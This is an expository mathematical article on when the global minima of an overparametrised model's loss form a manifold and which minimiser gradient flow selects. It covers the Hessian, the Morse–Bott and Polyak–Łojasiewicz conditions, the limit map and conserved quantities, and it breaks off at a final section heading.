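# Which minimiser gradient flow selects when the global minima form a manifold

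## When do the global minima of a loss form a manifold?

To train a machine learning model is to choose its parameters. A model with D of them has a parameter vector w in R^D, and training uses n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ. A loss function L(w) measures how far the model's predictions f(w; xᵢ) fall from the targets. A common choice, and the most convenient one here, is half the sum of the squared errors:

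L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps the opposite way. As the step size goes to zero, these steps approach a smooth curve that solves dw/dt = −∇L(w), which is called gradient flow. The Hessian ∇²L(w) is the D × D matrix of second derivatives. For a unit vector v, vᵀ∇²L(w)v is the curvature of the loss in the direction v. At a minimum, the null space (or kernel) of the Hessian consists of the directions in which the loss has no curvature.

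In classical statistics, the examples outnumber the parameters, no w fits all of them, and the best fit is usually an isolated point. Neural networks often have more parameters than examples. A model is overparametrised when it has more parameters than constraints, and it interpolates when f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example, so that L = 0. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of interpolation in deep learning, notes that simple gradient methods can often easily fit nonlinear networks to arbitrary data. If one exact fit exists, there are usually infinitely many, and gradient flow ends at one of them. Knowing the shape of the whole set helps us work out which one.

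### Counting constraints

The simplest model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) predicts the sum of two numbers as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights fit this example exactly if w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the global minima form a line in the plane. The point (1, 1) on this line performs addition, while (0, 2) also fits the example but gets almost every other sum wrong. In general, the exact fits of a linear model with D weights and n linearly independent equations form a flat subspace of dimension D − n.

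For a nonlinear model, let F(w) be the vector of all n predictions and y the vector of targets. The exact fits form the set Γ where F(w) = y. Let J(w) be the Jacobian of F, the n × D matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th prediction with respect to the parameters. J has full rank when its n rows are linearly independent. Every small change in the n predictions then results from some small change in the parameters. Where the rank is lower, some linear combination of the predictions stays constant to first order as the parameters change.

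If F is smooth and J has rank n at every point of Γ, then Γ is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension D − n. This is the regular value theorem, also known as the preimage theorem, and it follows from the implicit function theorem. Rank n means that some n columns of J form an invertible square block, so near each point of Γ the n equations determine the n parameters belonging to those columns as smooth functions of the others. The other D − n parameters serve as local coordinates on Γ.

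Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, use this argument to explain why overparametrised models have manifolds of minima. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random part of the data.) They add that J has rank n exactly when the n × n matrix JJᵀ is invertible. This matrix is known as the neural tangent kernel, where "kernel" means a measure of similarity between examples, not a null space. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, define overparametrisation as J having full rank, so a surplus of parameters is not enough.

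A model with several outputs has one constraint per output for each example. With a million parameters, 10,000 examples and ten outputs, there are 100,000 constraints, so by this count the manifold has dimension 900,000.

Rank n is sufficient for Γ to be a manifold, but not necessary. If the same example is added to the training set twice, J has two identical rows and its rank falls below n, but the duplicate doesn't change Γ. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) covers such cases with a weaker condition. If J has the same rank r throughout a neighbourhood of Γ, then Γ is a smooth manifold of dimension D − r. If the rank changes from point to point, Γ may not be a manifold.

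### The Hessian at an exact fit

For the squared loss the chain rule gives ∇L = Jᵀ(F − y). A second differentiation gives

∇²L(w) = J(w)ᵀJ(w) + Σᵢ (f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(w; xᵢ).

On Γ every error f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so the sum is zero and the Hessian is JᵀJ. The curvature of the loss at an exact fit therefore depends only on the first derivatives of the model. Dropping the ½ from the loss would double the Hessian, and averaging over the examples would divide it by n, but neither constant affects the kernel.

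The kernel of JᵀJ equals the kernel of J. If JᵀJv = 0, then ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv = 0 and therefore Jv = 0; the other direction is immediate. To bring in the geometry, take any smooth curve w(s) that stays inside Γ. Along it F(w(s)) = y, and differentiating in s gives J w′(s) = 0. Every tangent vector of Γ therefore lies in the kernel of J. When J has rank n, the tangent space and the kernel both have dimension D − n, so they are the same space:

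ker ∇²L(w) = ker J(w) = tangent space of Γ at w.

The Hessian at each point of Γ thus has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues. The directions of zero curvature are exactly those tangent to Γ, and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to Γ.

### A two-parameter example

The smallest nonlinear case has D = 2 and n = 1:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

This is the loss of a two-layer linear network with one weight in each layer, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. The minima form the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch with both weights positive and one with both negative. The Jacobian is the row g = (b, a), which vanishes only at the origin. The origin is not on the hyperbola, so the theorem applies and gives dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

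The Hessian at a general point has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. On the hyperbola, ab = 1, so the off-diagonal entries equal ab and the matrix is ggᵀ. Its eigenvalues are a² + b², in the direction g, and 0, in the direction (a, −b), because g · (a, −b) = ba − ab = 0. The direction (a, −b) is tangent to the hyperbola, since the curve b = 1/a has slope −1/a² = −b/a. At (2, ½), for instance, the curvature is 4.25 along g = (½, 2) and zero along (2, −½).

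This loss is not convex, even close to its minima. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, while their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of about 0.16. The determinant of the Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which turns negative as soon as ab exceeds 1, so every neighbourhood of every minimiser contains points where the loss curves downward in some direction. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that overparametrised models typically have losses that are not convex near their minima, because the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set and a curved manifold is not convex. The paper concludes that convexity is unsuitable for analysing these models and replaces it with an inequality that holds near most such minima.

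### The Morse–Bott condition and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Much of the theory of gradient flow near Γ assumes the Morse–Bott condition, which requires that Γ be a smooth manifold and that the kernel of the Hessian at each point of Γ be exactly the tangent space. The kernel always contains the tangent space, because the gradient is zero all along Γ. The condition rules out any other directions in the kernel, so the loss grows quadratically in every direction normal to Γ. The loss (ab − 1)⁴ has the same minima as the running example but fails the condition, because its Hessian is zero at all of them. For the squared loss, the calculation above shows that the condition holds whenever J has full rank on Γ.

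The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, PŁ for short, looks quite different. With L* for the minimum value of the loss and some constant μ > 0, it reads

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ (L(w) − L*).

The inequality means that the loss must be steep wherever it is far above its minimum. A region where the inequality holds contains no saddle points, plateaus or local minima above L*. Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so while the flow stays in such a region, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). Liu and colleagues derive the inequality for the squared loss by writing r = F − y for the vector of errors. Then ½‖∇L‖² = ½ rᵀJJᵀr, which is at least L times the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. In the two-parameter example, JJᵀ is the number a² + b², so the bound is an equality, ½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L.

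PŁ involves only first derivatives and does not assume that the minima form a manifold. Rebjock and Boumal proved that, for any loss with continuous second derivatives, it is still equivalent to the Morse–Bott condition near a minimum. A Taylor expansion shows that Morse–Bott implies PŁ. If the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian on Γ is μ, then PŁ holds nearby with any constant below μ. The converse is more surprising, because it shows that a bound on the gradient implies that the minimisers form a smooth surface.

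To see why, suppose the minimisers formed a cross, two perpendicular lines in the plane. The Hessian would be zero at the crossing point, because the gradient is zero along both lines. At any other point of the cross, however close, PŁ forces the Hessian to have an eigenvalue of at least μ. Eigenvalues of a continuous Hessian cannot jump from μ to 0, so the cross is impossible. Similarly, in the general proof, every nonzero eigenvalue at a minimiser is at least μ, so the rank of the Hessian cannot change between neighbouring minimisers. The implicit function theorem then uses this constant rank to show that the minimisers form a manifold.

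The second derivatives must be continuous here. The function x²y²/(x² + y²), set to 0 at the origin, satisfies PŁ and has continuous first derivatives, but its second derivatives are not continuous at the origin. Its minimisers form a cross, which is not a manifold at the origin.

Rebjock and Boumal's equivalence includes two more conditions common in optimisation. Quadratic growth requires the excess loss to be at least (μ/2) times the squared distance to the set of minimisers. An error bound requires the length of the gradient to be at least μ times that distance. Any of the four conditions implies the others in some neighbourhood, with a slightly smaller μ, so assuming PŁ near the minima implies that they form a manifold there.

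All of this holds only locally. In the two-parameter example, the origin has zero gradient and a loss of ½, so no positive μ works on the whole plane. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) implies that no other smooth loss with the same minima satisfies PŁ on the whole plane either. It proves that if a smooth function satisfies PŁ on all of R^D, its set of minimisers is connected and contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. This rules out a hyperbola, which has two separate branches, and a circle, which is connected but not contractible. The proof studies the map from each starting point to the end of its gradient flow. The paper also shows that every such function is a squared loss plus a constant, L* + ‖φ(w)‖², where the Jacobian of φ has full rank everywhere.

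### Do neural networks satisfy the rank condition?

Nobody can check the rank of J at every exact fit of a large network. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, avoids this check by adjusting the targets while keeping the network fixed. Call a target vector y bad if some w fits it exactly and J(w) has rank below n. By Sard's theorem, a standard result on smooth maps, the set of bad vectors has volume zero in R^n. If the given targets are bad, an arbitrarily small shift makes them good, and the regular value theorem then applies. Cooper concludes that for a network of any architecture with a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function inside each neuron) and D > n, the set of exact fits is generically either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension D − n.

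Cooper rules out the empty case for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons. The proof constructs an exact fit using an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increases smoothly for positive ones. It projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, sorts them, and places one neuron's threshold just before each. Neuron j then responds to example j and later ones but to no earlier one. The matrix of responses is therefore triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so it is invertible and some choice of output weights fits the data exactly.

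The journal version is Cooper (2021), *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. For b outputs per example the dimension becomes D − bn, and the manifold may have several pieces, as Cooper (2020) points out in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*. In the same paper, the dimension count covers networks of realistic size, which Cooper puts at a width of around √n, but the guarantee that an exact fit exists needs a width of n, which is more than practical networks have. For practical networks, the evidence that exact fits exist is that training finds them.

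The theorem also holds only generically, meaning for almost every target vector. Real targets are often whole numbers, such as class labels, and whole-number vectors form a set of volume zero. It would be odd if class labels were systematically exceptions, but the theorem does not rule out that any particular data set is one.

Measurements agree fairly well with the theory. Cooper cites earlier experiments in which the Hessian of a trained network had many eigenvalues near zero, some clearly positive ones, and a few small negative ones. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at an exact minimiser, so those runs had presumably stopped slightly short of one.

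### Where the picture fails

If the target in the two-parameter example is 0 instead of 1, the loss becomes ½(ab)² and its minima are the two coordinate axes. The axes cross at the origin, where J = (0, 0), so the minima do not form a manifold there. Such a point is called singular. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025), which studies networks with polynomial activations, makes the same distinction between smooth points, where the kernel of the Jacobian is the tangent space, and singular points, where the Jacobian's rank drops. According to Liu and colleagues' parameter count, the points where J loses rank typically form a set of dimension n − 1 inside R^D. For n = 1 these points are isolated, and in this example the origin is the only one.

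Musat plots a two-layer linear network with this kind of singularity and then proves, again with Sard's theorem, that for almost every data set the exact fits include no singular point. In the example, a singular point occurs only when the target is 0, and any other target ε gives a smooth hyperbola ab = ε.

But a good target can be close to a bad one. When the target is ε = 0.01, the point (0.1, 0.1) is a minimiser, and the curvature across the valley there is a² + b² = 0.02, compared with 2 at the point (1, 1) when the target is 1. The manifold is still smooth and the Morse–Bott condition still holds, but the curvature is a hundred times smaller. Sard's theorem gives no lower bound on μ, and near such a point the e^(−2μt) rate guarantees only very slow convergence.

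"Almost every" may also not cover the special case of targets that a smaller network can reproduce exactly. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies shallow networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), where the target is also a network of this kind, with k neurons. A model with exactly k neurons has k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons. With even one extra neuron there are infinitely many, and they form a manifold because the extra neuron is redundant, regardless of the number of examples. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) finds that in two-layer networks wider than necessary, the global minima consist of many flat subspaces that are connected to one another. The union of these subspaces is not a manifold wherever two of them cross.

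ReLU poses a separate problem because the theorems above require smooth functions and ReLU has a corner at zero. It divides parameter space into regions where the loss is smooth, separated by boundaries of zero volume. The results hold inside each region but can fail where Γ crosses a boundary. Cooper's theorem is still the usual reference for smooth sets of exact fits. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), for example, cites it as a way to extend its bounds to networks with smooth activations.

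Sometimes no choice of parameters fits the data exactly. Liu and colleagues observe that the largest models train on data sets so big that the numbers of constraints and parameters are comparable. For most of training, the loss of such a model can look like that of an overparametrised one, with ordinary local minima appearing only once the loss is small.

In classification, the loss may have no global minimum, however many parameters the model has. The usual logarithmic loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. With one example and one parameter, for instance, the loss L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)) is positive for every w and tends to 0 as w grows, so no finite w attains the infimum of 0. Gradient flow obeys dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), and w increases forever, roughly like log t. The same happens whenever a model can separate the classes perfectly and raise its confidence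 by scaling up its weights. Γ is then empty and the flow has no endpoint. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, exclude these problems by assuming that the flow stays bounded. With a squared loss, ½(w − 1)², the one-parameter example does have a minimum, at w = 1.

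## Does gradient flow settle at one minimiser, and how does it depend on the start?

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that gradient flow from any starting point w₀ has exactly one solution, which continues for all time, if the loss has a lower bound and a locally Lipschitz gradient (one that, on any bounded region, changes at most in proportion to the distance moved). The start therefore determines the whole path, but this does not guarantee that the path converges to a point.

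The loss always converges to some value, because it falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² and cannot fall below L*. The integral of ‖∇L‖² over all time is therefore at most L(w₀) − L*. Since the flow moves at speed ‖∇L‖, this bounds the integral of its squared speed. The length of the path is the integral of the speed itself, which may still be infinite. For example, a point moving at speed 1/(1 + t) travels infinitely far, even though its squared speed has a finite integral. So the flow could keep slowing down without ever converging to a point.

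### Why bounded trajectories converge

A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of them. Łojasiewicz showed that near any critical point w* of an analytic loss there are constants C > 0 and α between ½ and 1 (with 1 excluded) such that

|L(w) − L(w*)|^α ≤ C‖∇L(w)‖.

The gradient may shrink near w*, but its norm stays at least a positive constant times the remaining loss, L(w) − L(w*), raised to the power α. The PŁ inequality is the case α = ½. Flatter minima need a larger α; for L(w) = w⁴ it is ¾.

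This inequality limits how far the flow can still travel. Let E = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss. Along the flow,

d/dt E^(1−α) = −(1 − α) E^(−α) ‖∇L‖² ≤ −((1 − α)/C) ‖∇L‖.

Integrating both sides shows that the remaining length is at most (C/(1 − α)) E^(1−α), as long as the path stays where the inequality holds.

If the trajectory is bounded, it keeps coming arbitrarily close to at least one point w*. This w* must be a critical point, since otherwise the loss would drop by a fixed amount on every visit. On some visit, the flow is so close to w*, and E so small, that the remaining length is less than the distance to the edge of the region where the inequality holds. The flow then stays in that region, so its total length is finite and it converges to w*.

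For the PŁ inequality with constant μ, the bound on the length becomes √(2E/μ). In the two-parameter example, the flow from (2, 0) starts with a loss of ½. We can take μ = 4, because μ is the smallest value of a² + b² on the path and that sum is smallest at the start. The flow can therefore travel at most 0.5.

*On gradients of functions definable in o-minimal structures* (Kurdyka, 1998) extends the theorem beyond analytic functions to definable ones. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets, closed under the usual logical operations, in which every set on the real line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to such a structure. As Boursier and colleagues point out, definable functions include most losses used in applications, including finite combinations of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Kurdyka's version replaces the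 power of E with a more general increasing function ψ that satisfies ψ′(E)‖∇L‖ ≥ 1, so the flow's remaining length is at most ψ(E).

Bolte and colleagues later extended the result to nonsmooth functions, according to *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (2023). This matters for ReLU networks because their losses have corners. For analytic losses, the direction from the limit point to the moving point also converges, so the flow cannot spiral endlessly around its limit. This stronger result, also described in the same paper, was known as Thom's gradient conjecture until it was proved.

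All of these results assume a bounded trajectory. For definable losses with a lower bound, *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) proves that either the flow converges to a critical point or its distance from the origin tends to infinity, as with the logarithmic loss. An unbounded trajectory therefore cannot keep returning to a bounded region.

### A smooth loss on which the flow circles for ever

Without analyticity or definability, smoothness is not enough. The standard counterexample, often called the Mexican hat, is a loss on the plane in polar coordinates r and θ. For r < 1, let s = 1/(1 − r²) and

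L(r, θ) = e^(−s) [1 − A sin(θ − s)], where A = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴).

For r ≥ 1, let L = 0. Inside the disc, A < 1, so the loss is positive. As r approaches 1, s tends to infinity, and the factor e^(−s) makes the loss and all its derivatives tend to zero, so the two pieces join smoothly. (At the centre of the disc the formula has only three continuous derivatives, but a local change repairs this without affecting the argument.) The sine term creates a groove in the slope that winds around the disc infinitely many times as it approaches the edge.

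One trajectory is the curve θ = s. To check this, note that on the curve the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so

∂L/∂θ = −A e^(−s) and ∂L/∂r = −(1 − A) s′ e^(−s), with s′ = 2r/(1 − r²)².

In polar coordinates the flow has slope dθ/dr = (1/r²)(∂L/∂θ)/(∂L/∂r). Substituting gives A/(r²(1 − A)s′), which simplifies to 2r/(1 − r²)². This equals s′, the slope of the curve θ = s, so the flow follows this curve. Along it, r increases towards 1 while θ grows without limit. Each lap is nearly 2π long and divides the loss by about 535, so the loss tends to zero while the flow keeps circling forever.

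The minimisers here fill the whole region r ≥ 1. If we instead set L = e^(−1/(r²−1)) for r > 1, they form exactly the unit circle, a smooth manifold, and the flow inside the disc doesn't change. So having minimisers that form a manifold doesn't guarantee that the flow settles at one of them. The Morse–Bott condition fails in this example because the Hessian is zero on the circle. Where the condition holds, PŁ holds nearby and the length bound follows, even if the loss is neither analytic nor definable.

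### Where the flow can stop

The convergence theorems show that the flow converges to a critical point, which need not be a global minimum. For the squared loss, the gradient ∇L = Jᵀ(F − y) is zero at this endpoint. If J has rank n there, Jᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero, so F = y. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024) state in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation* that wherever the flow of an overparametrised model stops, either the model interpolates the data or J has rank below n.

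In the two-parameter example the only point where J loses rank is the origin, and some starts do lead there. The flow is

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b, db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

If b = −a at the start, then b = −a at all later times, and da/dt = −a(a² + 1), so both weights shrink to zero. The origin is a saddle point because the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The starting points that lead to it form a line, which has zero area.

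Boursier and colleagues cite work showing that gradient descent with finite steps avoids saddle points from almost every start, provided each saddle has a direction of strictly negative curvature. The argument carries over to gradient flow. It rules out convergence only to saddles of this kind, so a local minimum with loss above L*, at a point where J has lost rank, can still attract a set of starts with positive volume.

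### The limit map and its fibres

Let φ(w, t) be the point that the flow from w reaches at time t. The limit map is

Φ(w) = lim φ(w, t) as t → ∞,

wherever the limit exists. The basin of Γ is the set of starts for which Φ(w) lies on Γ.

Φ is constant along each trajectory, because every point on a trajectory flows to the same endpoint. Φ also fixes every point of Γ, because the gradient is zero there. Applying Φ twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once, which makes Φ a retraction of the basin onto Γ. Differentiating Φ(w(t)) with respect to time gives DΦ(w)∇L(w) = 0, where DΦ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ. Li and colleagues use this identity to remove the fast part of the motion from their analysis of stochastic gradient descent.

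The fibre of a minimiser p is the set of all w with Φ(w) = p, so two starting points lead to the same endpoint exactly when they lie in the same fibre. The flow stays in the fibre where it starts, and the fibre of p meets Γ only at p. Near Γ the fibres are smooth sheets of dimension n, one through each point of Γ, and together they fill the basin. In the earlier example with a million parameters and 100,000 constraints, each fibre has dimension 100,000.

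Within the basin, small changes in the start cause only small changes in the endpoint. If L has continuous third derivatives and satisfies the Morse–Bott condition, then Φ has continuous second derivatives near Γ, a result that Li and colleagues credit to Falconer (1983). The same smoothness extends to the whole basin because the flow from any start w there reaches the neighbourhood of Γ within some finite time T. The map w ↦ φ(w, T) is smooth, since solutions of a smooth differential equation depend smoothly on their starting points, and Φ(w) = Φ(φ(w, T)), so Φ is also smooth at w.

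The Morse–Bott condition is sufficient for this but not necessary. The loss (ab − 1)⁴ does not satisfy it, but its gradient points in the same direction as that of ½(ab − 1)² at every point. The two flows follow the same paths at different speeds, so Φ is the same for both.

Φ can be discontinuous at the boundary of a basin. Gradient flow started on the boundary converges to a saddle or has no limit, and two starting points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still flow to points far apart.

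Networks usually start from random weights, so the endpoint of gradient flow is random too. The probability that it lies in some part S of Γ is the probability of starting in the union of the fibres of Φ over S. Which minimisers gradient flow is likely to select therefore depends on how the starting distribution is spread over the fibres.

### Linear regression

In linear regression Φ has an exact formula. Let X be the n × D matrix whose rows are the inputs, so that L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖². The flow is dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y). Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, solve it with the pseudoinverse X⁺, the matrix for which X⁺y is the least-squares solution of smallest norm. Because Xᵀ(XX⁺y − y) = 0, the difference z = w − X⁺y obeys dz/dt = −XᵀXz, and therefore

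z(t) = exp(−tXᵀX) z(0).

Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, the exponential is e^(−λt). It decays to zero if λ > 0 and stays at 1 if λ = 0. In the limit only the part of z(0) in the null space of X survives. The matrix I − X⁺X extracts this part, and it sends X⁺y itself to zero. The endpoint is therefore

Φ(w₀) = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

In the second form, y − Xw₀ is the vector of errors at the start, and X⁺ turns it into the change the flow makes to the weights. In Musat's addition example, with the single training example 1 + 1 = 2, X is the row (1, 1) and X⁺ is the column (0.5, 0.5). From w₀ = (0, 1) the model predicts 1 instead of 2, so each weight gains 0.5 and the flow ends at (0.5, 1.5), where the model predicts 5.5 for 5 + 2.

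Every change in the weights during training is a linear combination of the inputs, because ∇L = Xᵀ(Xw − y). The fibres are therefore parallel translates of the span of the inputs, perpendicular to Γ. If the starting weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance σ², the endpoint is normal with mean X⁺y and covariance σ²(I − X⁺X). The endpoint varies only in directions about which the training data contain no information.

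### The two-parameter example

Multiplying the first equation of the flow by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, −(ab − 1)ab. Hence a da/dt = b db/dt, and the quantity

c = a² − b²

stays constant. The endpoint also satisfies ab = 1. Putting b = 1/a into the definition of c gives a⁴ − ca² − 1 = 0, a quadratic equation in a² with one positive root:

a² = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

If both starting weights are positive, both final weights are positive too, so at Φ(a₀, b₀), a is the positive square root and b = 1/a. Nguyen and Montúfar derive the same formula for a general target, with the 4 replaced by 4 times the squared target.

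If the flow starts at (2, 0), then c = 4 and it ends where a² = 2 + √5, at about (2.058, 0.486). The path is about 0.49 long, just under the bound of 0.5 from the PŁ inequality.

The formula also holds for some negative weights. Adding the two equations gives d(a + b)/dt = −(ab − 1)(a + b), so a + b never changes sign. Gradient flow therefore ends on the positive branch of the hyperbola if a + b > 0 at the start, and on the negative branch if a + b < 0.

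| Start | c | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.058, 0.486) |
| (4, 1) | 15 | (3.882, 0.258) |
| (3, 3) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.19 | (1.049, 0.954) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0), the saddle |
| (1, −1.1) | −0.21 | (−0.949, −1.054) |

The last three rows show the jump across the line a + b = 0, which separates the two basins. The starts on either side of (1, −1) end close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are about 2.8 apart. Starts close to the origin also have c near 0, so they end near one of these two points.

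The fibres are the curves on which c is constant, cut off at the line a + b = 0. They are also hyperbolas, except that the fibre of (1, 1), where c = 0, is the ray a = b > 0. Unlike the fibres in linear regression, the hyperbolas are curved, but all the fibres still meet Γ at right angles.

Suppose that a and b start as independent standard normal variables. By symmetry, the flow ends on each branch with probability ½. One final weight is more than twice the other in magnitude exactly when |c| > 1.5. This happens with probability about 29%, because c = (a − b)(a + b) is the product of two independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 2.

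### Quantities that stay constant whatever the data

In this example a single conserved quantity fixes the endpoint within each basin. In larger models, whether conserved quantities fix the endpoint depends on how many there are. It would be convenient if they did, because they are easy to evaluate at the start.

For any fixed data set, Φ is constant along every trajectory, so it supplies the D − n independent conserved functions needed to determine the minimiser. But finding these functions amounts to solving the flow. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) studies functions that stay constant for every data set. These depend only on the model's architecture.

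Along the flow, a function h(w) changes at the rate −∇h · ∇L. Their test uses the fact that h stays constant for every data set exactly when ∇h is perpendicular, at every w, to every gradient that a training example could produce. Many models depend on their parameters only through certain combinations φ₁(w), φ₂(w) and so on. For linear networks and two-layer ReLU networks with the usual losses, it is then enough to check that ∇h is perpendicular to each ∇φⱼ. The two-parameter model depends only on the product ab, whose gradient is (b, a). The gradient of a² − b² is (2a, −2b), and its inner product with (b, a) is 2ab − 2ab = 0, so a² − b² stays constant along the flow.

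Linear regression has no conserved quantities of this kind except constants. The gradient from one example is a multiple of its input x, and x can point in any direction, so ∇h would have to be perpendicular to all of R^D and therefore zero. Φ still has an exact formula, so a lack of such conserved quantities does not mean that the endpoint is hard to find.

For a two-layer linear network, write the model as UVᵀx, where U and V each have r columns, one per hidden neuron. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product UVᵀ. Then dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −GᵀU, and the product rule gives

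d(UᵀU)/dt = −(VᵀGᵀU + UᵀGV) = d(VᵀV)/dt.

So all the entries of the r × r matrix UᵀU − VᵀV stay constant, whatever G is. The matrix is symmetric, so it has at most r(r + 1)/2 distinct entries. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, when U stacked on top of V has full rank, every other conserved quantity is a function of these. In two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the only independent conserved quantities are the diagonal entries, which give, for each hidden neuron, the squared length of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights.

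Marcotte and colleagues describe conservation laws as a weak form of implicit bias, and they can be very weak in large networks. For example, a ReLU network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has 101,000 parameters and 1,000 conserved quantities. If it fits 10,000 examples and the rank condition holds, Γ has dimension 91,000. Fixing the conserved quantities removes at most 1,000 dimensions, so the set of candidate endpoints still has at least 90,000.

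Depth does little to increase the number of conserved quantities. Nguyen and Montúfar find all of them for a class of deep networks whose activation functions are powers, such as z². There is again one per hidden neuron: the squared norm of its incoming weights and bias, minus the exponent times the squared norm of its outgoing weights. For linear networks with more than two layers, Marcotte and colleagues found no further conserved quantities in their computations, but left open whether any exist.

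### Four symmetries, three conserved quantities

In physics, Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of a system. Neural networks also have many symmetries, but Nguyen and Montúfar show that symmetries and conserved quantities do not always pair up under gradient flow. They do pair up when multiplying a by a factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves ab unchanged, since this symmetry corresponds to the conserved quantity a² − b². Their smallest counterexample is the two-layer linear network in which U and V are 2 × 2 matrices.

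For any invertible 2 × 2 matrix S, replacing U by US and V by V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves UVᵀ unchanged. S has four entries, so there are four independent continuous symmetries. Two of them rescale one hidden neuron each, one mixes the two neurons by a hyperbolic rotation, and one mixes them by an ordinary rotation. Gradient flow conserves UᵀU − VᵀV, but this 2 × 2 matrix is symmetric, so it gives only three independent conserved quantities. No others exist, so the ordinary rotation has no corresponding conserved quantity.

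The reason is that a conserved quantity has to meet an extra condition. Each symmetry moves the parameters along a vector field that is perpendicular to every possible gradient of the loss. For any conserved quantity h, the field ∇h is also perpendicular to all of these gradients, but it must be the gradient of a function as well, and not every vector field is. The field of a rotation, for example, goes around in closed loops, and no function can increase all the way around a loop.

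We can also see the gap by varying the data. If we follow the flow for one data set for a short time, then the flow for another, then run the first backwards and then the second backwards, the path usually fails to close. The small leftover displacement points along the Lie bracket of the two flows. A conserved quantity doesn't change during any of the four moves, so it can't change along this displacement either. In the 2 × 2 network, the possible gradients span four of the eight dimensions of parameter space. The leftover displacements add a fifth, which leaves room for only three independent conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues show more generally that, near a typical point, the number of independent conserved quantities is D minus the dimension spanned by the gradients and all their repeated brackets.

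Nguyen and Montúfar then work out what the missing quantity means for the endpoint. They train the network to multiply every input by a number α, so that the minimisers satisfy UVᵀ = αI. These are four equations in eight unknowns, and Γ has dimension 4. Let H₀ be the value of UᵀU − VᵀV at the start. Since V = α(U⁻¹)ᵀ on Γ, the matrix P = UᵀU satisfies P − α²P⁻¹ = H₀, and the solution looks just like the one for two weights:

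P = (H₀ + √(H₀² + 4α²I))/2.

P determines U only up to a rotation or reflection. The candidate endpoints are

(U, V) = (QP^(1/2), αQP^(−1/2)),

where Q is any orthogonal 2 × 2 matrix. They form a one-dimensional set, made up of two closed curves. The conserved quantities do fix the singular values of both matrices, and therefore how well conditioned the matrices are, but they leave Q open.

The start determines Q, but not through the conserved quantities. Suppose α = 1, U₀ = 2R and V₀ = 0, where R is a rotation. Then H₀ = 4RᵀR = 4I for every R, so the conserved quantities are the same for all these starts. If R = I, both matrices remain multiples of the identity and follow the two-parameter flow from (2, 0), so U and V end at 2.058 I and 0.486 I. For any other R, the trajectory is this one multiplied on the right by R, so U and V end at 2.058 R and 0.486 R, which is a different minimiser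 for each rotation.

All of these minimisers compute the same function, because the training data fix UVᵀ completely. With less data, the conserved quantities can leave the predictions undetermined. For example, a single training example with input (1, 0) and target (1, 0) fixes the first column of UVᵀ and leaves the second free. If H₀ = 0, the conserved quantities do not restrict the second column, because the singular value decomposition factors any 2 × 2 matrix into UVᵀ with UᵀU = VᵀV. Each start in the basin still leads to one particular second column, but finding it requires more than the conserved quantities.

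### Conserved quantities in a trained language model

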